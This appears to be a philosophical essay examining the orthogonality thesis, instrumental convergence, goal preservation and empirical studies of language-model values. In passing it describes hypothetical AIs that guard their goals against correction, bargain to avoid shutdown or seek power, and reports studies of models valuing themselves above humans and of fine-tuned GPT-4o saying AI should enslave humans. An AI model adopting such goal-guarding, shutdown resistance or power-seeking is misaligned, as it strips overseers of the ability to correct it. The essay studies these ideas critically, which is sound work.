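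The definition does settle what the thesis is about. Some critics say that nothing truly intelligent would devote itself to paperclips, the goal of the imaginary machine that Bostrom made famous. If they mean that such a machine would lack good sense, they are not using "intelligent" as Bostrom does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, puts this more bluntly in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article for the online encyclopaedia Arbital. He thinks that if a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures for collecting a star's energy, it hardly matters whether philosophers call the machine intelligent or its ends reasonable.

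Bostrom supports the thesis by claiming that an agent can search intelligently for plans to achieve any goal. He considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire beliefs, perhaps about what is good, that would change what it wants. Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire would answer this objection, and a person can accept that view without being a sceptic about ends.

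Bostrom does not rely on this view, however. He gives three ways in which the thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves:

- The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. A machine could conclude that counting grass is pointless, feel some pull to stop, and go on counting.
- However intelligent it became, the agent might never acquire such beliefs. A machine that predicts people well would have to know that they think hospitals worthwhile, but it would not have to think so itself.
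- The agent might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, while it still steers towards some final goal.

The suggestion about beliefs that never arise seems the strongest. An agent with an overriding desire would still have a motive opposing that desire, so it would not quite have the single-minded goal that Bostrom's examples suggest. And if nothing in an agent works like a desire, we need an explanation of what makes an outcome its goal rather than a mere result of what it does.

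Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. He says the thesis could still be true if an agent could be excellent at choosing means but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. He therefore leaves open that some ends are contrary to reason, which a sceptic denies. A critic would do better to argue that no agent could be excellent at choosing means without also having that faculty. Raz, for example, held that people use the same rational capacity in adopting ends as in pursuing them. If that is true of every possible mind, great skill at planning might bring some insight into which ends are worth pursuing. Bostrom says only that an agent could have the skill without the insight, and he needs some reason to think so.

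### Machines with a replaceable goal

Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, published a longer defence, *General Purpose Intelligence*, in 2013. He begins by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. A machine that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and a machine could not function if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material. He therefore defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal that is not too complex and does not refer to their own intelligence.

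He then considers machines that maximise expected utility, and says the thesis would be "trivially true" for some of them. These machines have a prescriptive utility function, meaning that a programmer writes it into the machine and the machine acts on it, whereas a descriptive utility function summarises preferences an agent already has. The programmer can change the machine's goal simply by writing a different function.

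Economists' utility functions usually describe what an agent prefers. The adviser's figure of 0.6 summarises the grass client's answers, so replacing it with 0.9 would not change what the client wants. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies only that such a summary exists for any ranking that satisfies the axioms, not that the agent contains a part someone could replace. Armstrong's machine has such a part because its programmers built it that way.

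We can state the argument without mentioning any theorem:

1. For more or less any level of intelligence, there could be a machine at that level that chooses whichever action it expects to score highest on a function its designers wrote.
2. The designers could have written a function for more or less any other final goal, and the machine would have been about as intelligent.
3. A machine that chooses in this way has the final goal that its function describes.
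4. So more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

This argument is valid. It uses decision theory only as a design for a machine, and it does not assume or imply that all goals are equally rational. A philosopher who thinks it irrational to count grass could accept every step and conclude that designers could build a very intelligent but irrational machine.

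Most of the dispute is about whether designers could change an agent's utility function while keeping its intelligence. One argument that this is possible uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which pursues whatever reward it is given as effectively as any agent could. No computer can run AIXI, but Armstrong says there are computable approximations. Yudkowsky also points to designs for agents that can reason about their own decisions, all of which leave a "free choice of utility function". As of early 2017, the computing time of the latest of these designs grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions the agent considers. If a proposition of size n took 2^(2^n) steps, size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and size 10 more than 10^308, so nobody could use such a design in practice.

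These designs are counterexamples to the claim that every possible intelligent agent must end up with the same goal. They are weaker evidence about machines that could actually be built. Yudkowsky replies that a critic would have to believe that engineers can make the designs efficient for benevolent goals but not for making paperclips, which he sees no reason to believe.

His positive argument for practical machines is a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would study metallurgy if it helped, and still take time to eat. To earn the money, they would have to answer questions such as "How many paperclips would this plan produce?", and a machine that pursued paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same questions.

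Yudkowsky needs only one point from Hume here, that people can answer such factual questions without first settling what is good. He quotes Hume's remark about preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, but takes it to mean that an agent with this preference could still form accurate beliefs and make effective plans. This claim concerns the agent's abilities and leaves open whether its preference is contrary to reason.

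Yudkowsky also considers whether arguments like his prove too much. Some possible minds presumably believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but nobody expects them to be good engineers. He answers that false arithmetic would make a machine's predictions worse, whereas wanting paperclips would not. This answer is plausible for any error that shows up in predictions. It would not persuade someone who thinks that understanding what is worthwhile is part of understanding the world, but that person would have to name something the paperclip machine would get wrong because it lacked that understanding.

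Many AI designs have no separate utility function, and neither do people. Armstrong therefore drops the utility maximiser after a page and argues from other cases. People with similar abilities have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and he expects that if people can build human-level AI, they could give it almost any goal a human has had. To extend the range of possible goals further, he imagines a man held at gunpoint, who will fill in forms or walk dogs with great care because he wants to live. Programmers could build the same arrangement into one machine, with a simple program that checks for progress and punishes the rest of the machine when there is none.

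This machine may not want to walk dogs for its own sake. The victim part wants only to avoid punishment, and the gunman part may be too simple to want anything. Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. The whole machine therefore has the goal of walking dogs, but so does a man who walks dogs only for money and always manages to find dogs to walk. The test does not make the distinction between final and instrumental goals that the thesis requires.

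Armstrong's example of an oracle is better. An oracle is a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen if people acted in various ways. If engineers could build one, they could connect it to an AI of human ability with any goal they liked. The AI would ask the oracle about its options and choose the best, and together they would pursue that goal with superhuman skill. Anyone who denies that a superintelligence could have a particular goal must therefore deny that such an oracle is possible, or explain why it would stop working when someone with that goal consulted it. The pair would be limited by the questions the AI thought to ask, but it could ask the oracle for suggestions.

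The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts the thesis for a reason unrelated to whether ends are rational. Commenting on the Arbital article, he called 99 per cent confidence in it far too high. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that powerful, practical systems could keep only certain goals, because engineers may be able to supervise only goals that concern the machine's own sensory data. Concern for human welfare could be among the goals they could not install. In that case the thesis would be false, and the danger to people would be greater than if it were true.

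### The argument that needs scepticism about ends

Someone could still defend the thesis by arguing that no end is irrational:

1. The coherence requirements of decision theory, which do not assess any final end taken by itself, are all that reason demands of preferences.
2. So no final end is irrational in itself.
3. A high level of intelligence rules out a final end only if that end is irrational in itself.
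4. So a high level of intelligence does not rule out any final end.

This argument is valid too, and its first step contains the exhaustiveness premise. Someone who already accepted scepticism on Hume's grounds could start from the second step without taking anything from decision theory.

Even a convinced sceptic about ends should hesitate to accept that intelligence rules out only irrational ends. Armstrong's goal that takes five planets to describe is unmanageable rather than irrational. Christiano's worry is similar, because the goals that engineers cannot install may be perfectly reasonable. Scepticism about ends is therefore not enough to establish the orthogonality thesis. It is also not necessary, since a machine could have an irrational end and still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, as could Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

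Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky do not argue in this way. Armstrong says that people who deny there are moral facts may find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but he sets the dispute about moral facts aside because no experiment can currently settle it. Yudkowsky says the thesis does not imply that all moralities have equal standing. He describes the paperclip machine as calculating only how many paperclips each action would produce, not whether paperclips are worth making, so watching it work would teach us nothing about whether they are.

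Yudkowsky thinks the thesis contradicts one view about morality, that knowing what is right must motivate any being that knows it. A philosopher who holds this view can reply that the paperclip machine does not really know what is right, even if it can predict everything people will say about the subject. Bostrom's suggestion about a missing faculty allows the same reply. The philosopher then has to explain what this knowledge requires beyond excellent prediction.

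### Two loose statements

Some authors who discuss whether AI systems will have good goals write as if decision theory or Bostrom had already established that goals and intelligence are separate. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang 2026) argues that AI systems need a separate layer to evaluate whether a goal is worth pursuing. To the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would do this anyway, Chang replies that "Bostrom formalized the point" that intelligence and final goals are logically independent. If intelligence implied wisdom, he argues, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and he takes it to be true.

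Bostrom stated the thesis and argued for it briefly, but did not prove it. Armstrong also says that Bostrom formalised it, but spends a whole paper defending it. Chang treats the thesis as established in replying to people whose view comes close to denying it, so his reply assumes what they dispute. He also says that intelligence accepts a goal and optimises within it, which repeats the invalid argument from definition. But he is not a sceptic about ends, because the layer he proposes would be pointless if no goal were worse than another.

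Heylighen (2026), a critic of the thesis, says in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that classical decision theory assumes intelligence and values are separate, because its variables for what an agent knows are independent of those for what it wants. He calls this "convenient for mathematical modeling" but unrealistic, since knowledge and values evolved together in living things.

In a model like Savage's, any probabilities can go with any utilities, but the model has no variable for intelligence. A man who is certain that the moon is made of cheese can satisfy Savage's axioms as well as an astronomer can. Decision theorists therefore do not assume that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If the orthogonality thesis depended on that assumption, it would matter a great deal whether it was realistic, but Armstrong argues for the thesis without the model.

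Heylighen's better argument challenges the claim that designers could change a machine's goal and leave its intelligence intact. No agent can examine every possible course of action. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns could go in roughly 4 × 10^88 ways, which he reckons is more than the number of particles in the universe. An intelligent agent has to ignore nearly all of them, and he thinks that its values do much of the selecting by picking out what is relevant. On this view, a machine devoted only to paperclips would lack these values and be unable to narrow down the possibilities.

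This shows that an intelligent machine must be good at picking out what is relevant, but not that it needs humane values to do so. Chess programs play superbly without examining 10^88 games, and programmers have adapted them to losing chess, in which the first player to lose all her pieces wins. The programs' criteria for which moves to consider changed with the goal. Heylighen can answer that chess is a closed world and that only long experience of many concerns could prepare an agent for an open one. That may be so, but then the dispute is about how learning works, and the independence of two variables in Savage's theory is irrelevant to that.

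### From possible goals to random draws

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. Bostrom adds in a note that the thesis does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose. In a list of premises reproduced in Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky claims that advanced AI is "not automatically nice" and that by default it does things people regard as harmful. The thesis supports the first claim, but the second needs further argument.

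Some versions of the argument treat an AI's goals as if they were drawn at random. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) summarises the case made by Yudkowsky's institute that a superhuman AI would probably have a design "drawn from the vast majority of mind-architectures" that do not fit human values. Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks the reasoning makes sense given its premises, but he does not accept them.

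Even if most possible minds would be bad for people, it does not follow that the next one that engineers build probably will be. White has twenty legal opening moves in chess, but most players start by advancing one of the two central pawns, so it would be a mistake to treat all twenty as equally likely. Parsons accused economists of a similar mistake when he said that they treated people's ends as random.

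The permutation argument holds that a coherent ranking of outcomes stays coherent when the outcomes are swapped around. This may make random goals look more natural than they are. The formal work also treats the swapped rankings as equally likely, but the axioms don't justify this further step because they don't describe where agents come from.

Gallow and Tarsney both take this step openly. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that her desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He admits that this is doubtful, because engineers who train Sia for a task may well give her a desire to perform it, but he grants the assumption to test instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. His version of the orthogonality thesis is stronger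 than Bostrom's, because it says that nothing in the nature of intelligence makes an agent "more inclined" to want some things than others. Bostrom claimed only that almost any final goal is possible for an agent at almost any level of intelligence, which is compatible with intelligence making some goals far more likely.

Gallow represents Sia's desires by a function that assigns a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for those that satisfy her better. He proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many such functions favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. We therefore can't work out what Sia will probably do by counting desires. Gallow has to add a probability distribution over desires, and he asks whether Sia is then more likely to choose a given action than if she picked one of her options at random.

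Gallow finds that Sia, his hypothetical agent, is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, and give her more choices later. He does not find a general bias towards surviving, acquiring resources or improving her own abilities. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, hoarding resources would delay her. Gallow concludes that, even with random desires, these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. One of his readers suggested that most agents with random desires would gather power early and use it later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what they would do in the decision under discussion.

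Tarsney defines randomness more carefully. He models an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals, so the probabilities describe the observer's ignorance, not how engineers choose goals. He calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be symmetric, so that swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely function. It must be regular, so that it does not rule out any range of utility functions in advance. And it must give zero probability to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, because such agents would have no goals. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and notes that this does not restrict what it wants.

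Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. Suppose that a left-hand door leads to a hospital, and a right-hand door leads to a choice between the same hospital and a counted lawn. An agent that prefers the lawn will go right. One that prefers the hospital can get it either way, so it tosses a coin. If the two preferences are equally likely and we ignore ties, the chance that the agent goes right is

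1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

Tarsney proves that when one of two options offers everything the other does and more, a random agent is always more likely than not to choose it. If that option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as an increase in power, because an agent that survives can normally do nothing and get the same result as if it had died.

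These results hardly depend on symmetry. Suppose training makes it 90 per cent likely that the agent prefers the hospital. The chance it goes right is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is still more than half. But Tarsney admits that real choices rarely have this form, because nearly every action rules out something that another action would leave possible.

Symmetry matters when neither door's options include the other's. Suppose the left-hand door leads only to the hospital, and the right-hand door leads to a choice between a counted lawn and a box of paperclips. If the agent is equally likely to like any of the three best, the chance that it goes right is 2/3. If training makes it 90 per cent likely that the agent likes the hospital best, the chance is only 1/10. The 2/3 figure depends mostly on assuming ignorance about what the agent likes, and someone who knows how engineers trained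 the agent should not assume that. Even with symmetry, Tarsney shows only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the wider range as the narrower one when the two do not overlap, as here. The extra options may appeal only to agents that would have chosen the wider range anyway.

The figures also depend on how we list the outcomes. Suppose the right-hand door lets the agent choose which of nine lawns to count, and the left-hand door still leads to the hospital. If each lawn is a separate outcome, the chance that the best outcome lies on the right is 9/10. If all nine count as one outcome, the chance is 1/2. To choose between the two lists, an observer has to decide which differences the agent might care about. This is a version of Broome's question about when two outcomes are really different, and an observer can't answer it just by assuming ignorance of the agent's goals.

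Neither author has to assume scepticism about ends, because a person can be ignorant of an agent's goals and still believe that many of the possible ones are irrational. The orthogonality thesis does help justify the model, because if intelligence tended to bring good goals, knowing that an agent was intelligent would give an observer a reason to abandon symmetry. But the thesis removes only that reason. An observer may have others, since designers usually have a purpose and choose how to train a system.

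Bostrom recognised this, and denied that his thesis makes machines unpredictable. He thought an observer could predict what a machine will do by knowing which goal its designers successfully gave it, by knowing that engineers copied the machine from a human mind, or by working out which means would serve almost any goal. He also thought that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human values, which is another reason to treat some goals as more likely than others. Heylighen thinks that present-day language models tend towards human values because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which usually defends decent behaviour and condemns crime. He may be right about what such models usually do, but he also says that developers have to train them to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so their knowledge can evidently serve other ends.

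Other philosophers question different parts of the argument from convergence. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, grants that intelligent agents could have any goal but argues that the argument still needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI might want power but not strongly enough to wipe people out, as states often seek power without destroying all their rivals. Tarsney defends only the premise that power is useful for most goals, and he expects this premise to help with predictions mainly when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. He is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear whether aligning AI systems with human aims will be hard.

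## Whether an intelligent agent would reconsider its goals

A machine that wants only paperclips would be less alarming if it sometimes asked whether paperclips were worth wanting. The client who counts blades of grass could ask the same about her counting after a year, and she might stop. Some philosophers think that any machine clever enough to endanger people would also be clever enough to ask this question. They suspect that defenders of the orthogonality thesis overlook this possibility because they take their idea of intelligence from decision theory.

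### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument that AI could end the human species.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true but that "intelligence" means something different in each. People who defend the first premise imagine something like a human mind, only better. They quote Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". They call this general intelligence. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill in reaching a given goal. They trace this idea to decision theory,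 which takes the agent's utility function as given. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

A defender could reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the second premise would then hold for only one part of a superintelligent agent, and the rest of the agent might reject the goal. So the defender has to use "intelligence" in the same sense throughout the argument.

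If both premises are about general intelligence, some critics find the second hard to believe. People reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could come to see that as pointless, so a mind that far exceeds ours should be able to as well. This is a good reason to expect many intelligent agents to think about their goals, but the orthogonality thesis allows for that. To refute it, a critic would have to show that no highly intelligent agent could keep a goal such as counting sand.

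If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already choose moves far better than people do, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. A Go program would become a threat only if it began to think about the world outside the game. It might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can think of bribery couldn't also come to think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

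They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. This general considers far more than the soldier does, but only to serve one fixed end, and she never asks whether the war is worth winning. In another of their examples, an adult playing chess lets a child win. He can drop the aim of winning because he already cares about the child's enjoyment, whereas a machine with a single goal has nothing to weigh it against.

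The line between the thoughts a Go program could have and those it would lack is also less arbitrary than they suggest. One thought they say it would lack is that stabbing a human hurts, so one should avoid it, other things being equal. A program that predicts people well would have to know that stabbing hurts, but it could plan perfectly well without accepting the recommendation to avoid it.

Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to imply that any goal is as good as any other. They suggest that a defender could rescue the argument with a form of relativism, on which we can compare two utility functions only by the standard of some further goal. This assumption is very close to scepticism about ends, and they complain that nobody has stated or justified it. The complaint would be fair if the argument needed the assumption, but the orthogonality thesis does not depend on scepticism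 about ends.

### Häggström's four cases

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) considers four ways a defender could deny that a superintelligent agent would reflect on a bad goal and abandon it.

- The agent cannot reflect on its goals. He rejects this, because people can, and a superintelligent agent by definition has all the relevant abilities that people have.
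- The agent can reflect but doesn't. He leaves this open. People seem to reflect more than other animals do, but how often a machine reflects may depend on its design.
- The agent reflects but doesn't revise its goals. This is his own view, apart from some special cases.
- The agent revises its goals but doesn't act on the revision. He rejects this too, because by an AI's goal he means whatever it acts to achieve.

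Rejecting the last case settles less than it seems to, because a machine might conclude that it ought to stop making paperclips and still keep making them. Its goal would not have changed by Häggström's definition, so he would have to count this under the third case. The machine would be just as dangerous to anyone who kept it from its raw materials.

He supports his view with a paperclip machine that starts to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. It would make fewer of them if it devoted itself to ecosystems, so it keeps its goal. An exception is when a more powerful machine orders it to switch and threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach if it refuses. If it obeys, the other machine will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The paperclip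 machine then gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

Häggström concludes that the argument for existential risk needs only instrumental intelligence, since he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. A superintelligent Go program could consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. But he thinks that to this program "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so it would reject the claim as false, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

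This is not a good answer, because it gives moral words a special meaning. A tobacco company does not refute its critics by using "harmful" to mean bad for sales. Häggström anticipates the complaint and gives a better answer. If the claim means that killing all humans would leave the world with less pleasure minus suffering, the program can work out that this is true and still not care. This answer does not require him to redefine moral words or to hold that all ends are equally rational.

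### Gandhi and the pill

The idea that a machine would protect its goal goes back to Omohundro, who claimed that almost all advanced systems will guard their utility functions against modification. Yudkowsky's illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to die, and he foresees that if he took the pill he would become a murderer, so he refuses it. We can put the argument in steps:

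1. An agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its present final goal best.
2. Adopting a different final goal would serve its present one less well than keeping it.
3. The agent foresees this.
4. So it will not choose to adopt a different final goal.

The second premise is false in the Kebnekaise case, and Bostrom describes other cases where it fails. Suppose programmers are about to switch off a machine, and it promises to look after their welfare if they leave it running. They won't believe the machine, since it would have no reason to keep its promise once it was safe. If it could rewrite its final goal to include keeping promises, and let them verify the change, it might survive. A machine might also delete part of its utility function because that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. Some agents also have goals about their own goals, such as a wish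 to become more compassionate.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument into theorems about three kinds of agent. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, which rewards winning, with one that always gives the top score of 1. To see how the three kinds differ, suppose the agent wins 60 per cent of its games now and would win 10 per cent if it stopped caring about winning, and that each later game counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The weights then add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the agents value their future games as follows.

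| Agent | How it judges the change | Keep the goal | Change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the new utility function | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By the present one, expecting to play as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By the present one, expecting to play worse | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, the ignorant agent is indifferent and may make it by accident, and only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent will never change itself in a way that serves its original utility function less well. So Omohundro's conclusion holds for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their present goals, but not for every intelligent agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could produce the hedonistic kind. The realistic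 kind has a drawback too, since it would resist designers who had written its goal badly and wanted to correct it.

The axioms of decision theory concern preferences at a single time, so we can't use them to predict which of these agents to expect. A man who prefers hospitals to lawns on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday can satisfy the axioms on both days. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who finds it puzzling that theorists have neglected even the possibility of updating a utility function. He points out that the formal theory allows a person to do this "while keeping the probability function fixed".

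Suppose the hospital client is choosing between a site in a valley and one on a hill. He puts the chance of a flood at 20 per cent. A valley hospital has a utility of 1 if there is no flood and 0 if there is, and a hill hospital has a utility of 0.7 either way. The valley has an expected utility of 0.8, so he prefers it. Then a new forecast leads him to raise his estimate of the chance of a flood to 40 per cent. The valley's expected utility falls to 0.6, and he switches to the hill.

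He could also have left the chance at 20 per cent and changed his utilities. If the valley hospital is now worth 0.75 without a flood and 0 with one, and the hill hospital 0.525 without a flood and 1.4 with one, the totals are

valley: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6

hill: 0.8 × 0.525 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.7.

These totals are the same as the ones he gets by changing his beliefs, so he makes the same choice. The axioms don't rule out changing how much he values a hospital in response to a forecast, though this would be absurd, because a forecast is evidence about floods and not about what a hospital is worth.

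The Gandhi argument therefore applies only to a coherent agent that also treats a change of goal as one more option and uses its present goal to evaluate that option. People sometimes think about their ends this way, for instance when they avoid a drug for fear of coming to want it. But it would be odd if they always did, because a similar argument would prove that nobody changes their beliefs. If the hospital client is sure that the valley never floods, he must think that believing the opposite would take him further from the truth. Yet he changes his mind when he sees the water rising, without first deciding that he should. The grass client might come to find counting pointless in the same way. And Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would change his ends without giving him any reason, could still listen to someone who argued that his ends were too narrow.

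A sceptic about ends will object that rising water is evidence against the client's belief, but nothing could be evidence against the other client's end. That may be right, but then anyone who uses the Gandhi argument to show that reflection never gives an agent new ends is relying on this scepticism, or something close to it.

Häggström comes close to doing this. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip machine couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. We could redescribe any change of goal this way, and then nobody would ever count as having changed a final goal. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final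 goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

For the orthogonality thesis, it is enough that designers could build a highly intelligent agent whose final goal changes only when the agent chooses to change it, and whose choices all serve the goal it already has. The realistic agent in the theorems is like this. It could think at length about whether winning at chess is worthwhile, and its conclusions would not change its goal. The thesis can be true even if people don't work this way and machines trained by present methods won't either. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent already knows what each change to itself would do, and they do not consider changes that other people make to it.

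Even an agent of this kind might have to interpret its goal. Bostrom mentions that an agent may need to restate its goal when its picture of the world changes. A machine that counts blades of grass could learn that bamboo is a grass, and would then have to decide whether bamboo leaves are blades. It can't settle this by asking which answer gives a higher count, because it doesn't yet know what to count. Wiggins and Richardson thought that people reason about their ends by making them more specific, and a machine with a fixed goal might have to do some of that too.

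### Whether intelligence brings insight into value

Realists about value believe that some goals are better than others whatever anyone wants. Many people who hold this view expect a superintelligent machine to discover which goals are better, much as it would discover truths of mathematics. Their objection to the orthogonality thesis needs three premises:

1. Some final goals are better than others, whatever anyone happens to want.
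2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn which goals these are.
3. Any agent that learned this would act on it.
4. So no sufficiently intelligent agent would go on pursuing a worthless goal.

Häggström labels the three premises moral realism, cognitivism and internalism, and calls their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He concedes that if all three are true, most of his reply fails and the paperclip machine will probably give up its goal of making paperclips. He doubts that all three are true, but thinks nobody should give the combination a probability of zero or one. He therefore concludes that the existential risk is smaller but still real.

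Refuting scepticism about ends only partly establishes the first premise, since an end could be irrational without being morally bad. The second premise is a separate claim, and the comparison with mathematics gives it limited support. Moral argument usually starts from judgments that people already find convincing, such as that pain is bad, and works towards a consistent view. A machine that started from quite different judgments might reach an equally consistent view without ever coming near the truth.

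Parfit's man, who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, has no false beliefs for greater intelligence to correct. If he is irrational all the same, then a person can understand his situation and still have an irrational end. The example therefore doesn't help the realist here, though it can seem to, because we would like to think that a cleverer man would see his mistake.

Philosophers have argued about the third premise for centuries. According to Müller and Cannon, Kant held that more rational beings have better insight into morality and stronger motives to follow it, and Hume denied this. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right, because an intelligent agent might have an overriding desire or lack the faculty for moral insight.

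Müller and Cannon consider a machine that sees that its goal is wrong but has no motive to change course. They say it might lack motivation altogether, and ask whether it could then be superintelligent or a threat to anyone. But a machine with no moral motives may have plenty of others, just as a burglar who feels no guilt still wants money. They also think that a defender who appeals to a machine unmoved by its own moral judgment no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But such a machine seems to be an instance of the thesis, because it is highly intelligent and still pursues a goal it knows to be wrong.

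Even if the realist's argument succeeded, people might not be safe. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, discusses the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that learned this and acted on it would have reason to turn as much matter as it could into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are inefficient by that standard. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and give up nearly all the rest of the accessible universe.

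The truth may also lie between the realist's conclusion and the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture an agent's goal changing as the agent reflects, and ask where it could settle. On the orthogonality thesis it could settle almost anywhere, and on the realist's view only at the goal that morality prescribes. If there are several goals at which it could settle, designers would have to find out which are good and start the machine close to one of those.

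### Values in trained models

Nobody can observe where a superintelligent agent's goal would settle, but researchers can observe how the preferences of current language models change as the models become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model saw two descriptions at a time and had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". Because the answer can depend on which option comes first, the researchers asked in both orders and recorded how often each option was chosen.

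They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these frequencies. Their method treats the utility of an outcome as varying from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x is ahead of y by 1 on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks x about 84 per cent of the time.

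Larger models had firmer preferences, and a utility function fitted their choices better. Their preferences were also less often circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices between pairs would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent were. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense".

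These results concern how consistent a model's preferences are, not what it prefers. If the outcomes were swapped, the preferences would contain just as few cycles. But Mazeika and colleagues also looked at what models prefer, and they report cases in which models valued themselves above humans despite developers' attempts to control what the models say. This counts against the hope that capability brings good values by itself. When they retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, even in situations outside the training, so developers can evidently change a capable model's stated values. It is less clear how much the answers reveal about the models' goals, because the models had to pick one option even if neither mattered to them, and choosing between descriptions of outcomes is very different from working to bring one about.

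Developers can also change a model's apparent values without meaning to. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it selected questions on other subjects, and it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security.

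The two versions of GPT-4o had learned about the world from the same material, yet their answers expressed very different values, as the orthogonality thesis allows. But the values did not vary independently, because narrow training on code also produced hostility to people. About four in five of the retrained model's answers were still unobjectionable, so it probably did not have harming people as its final goal.

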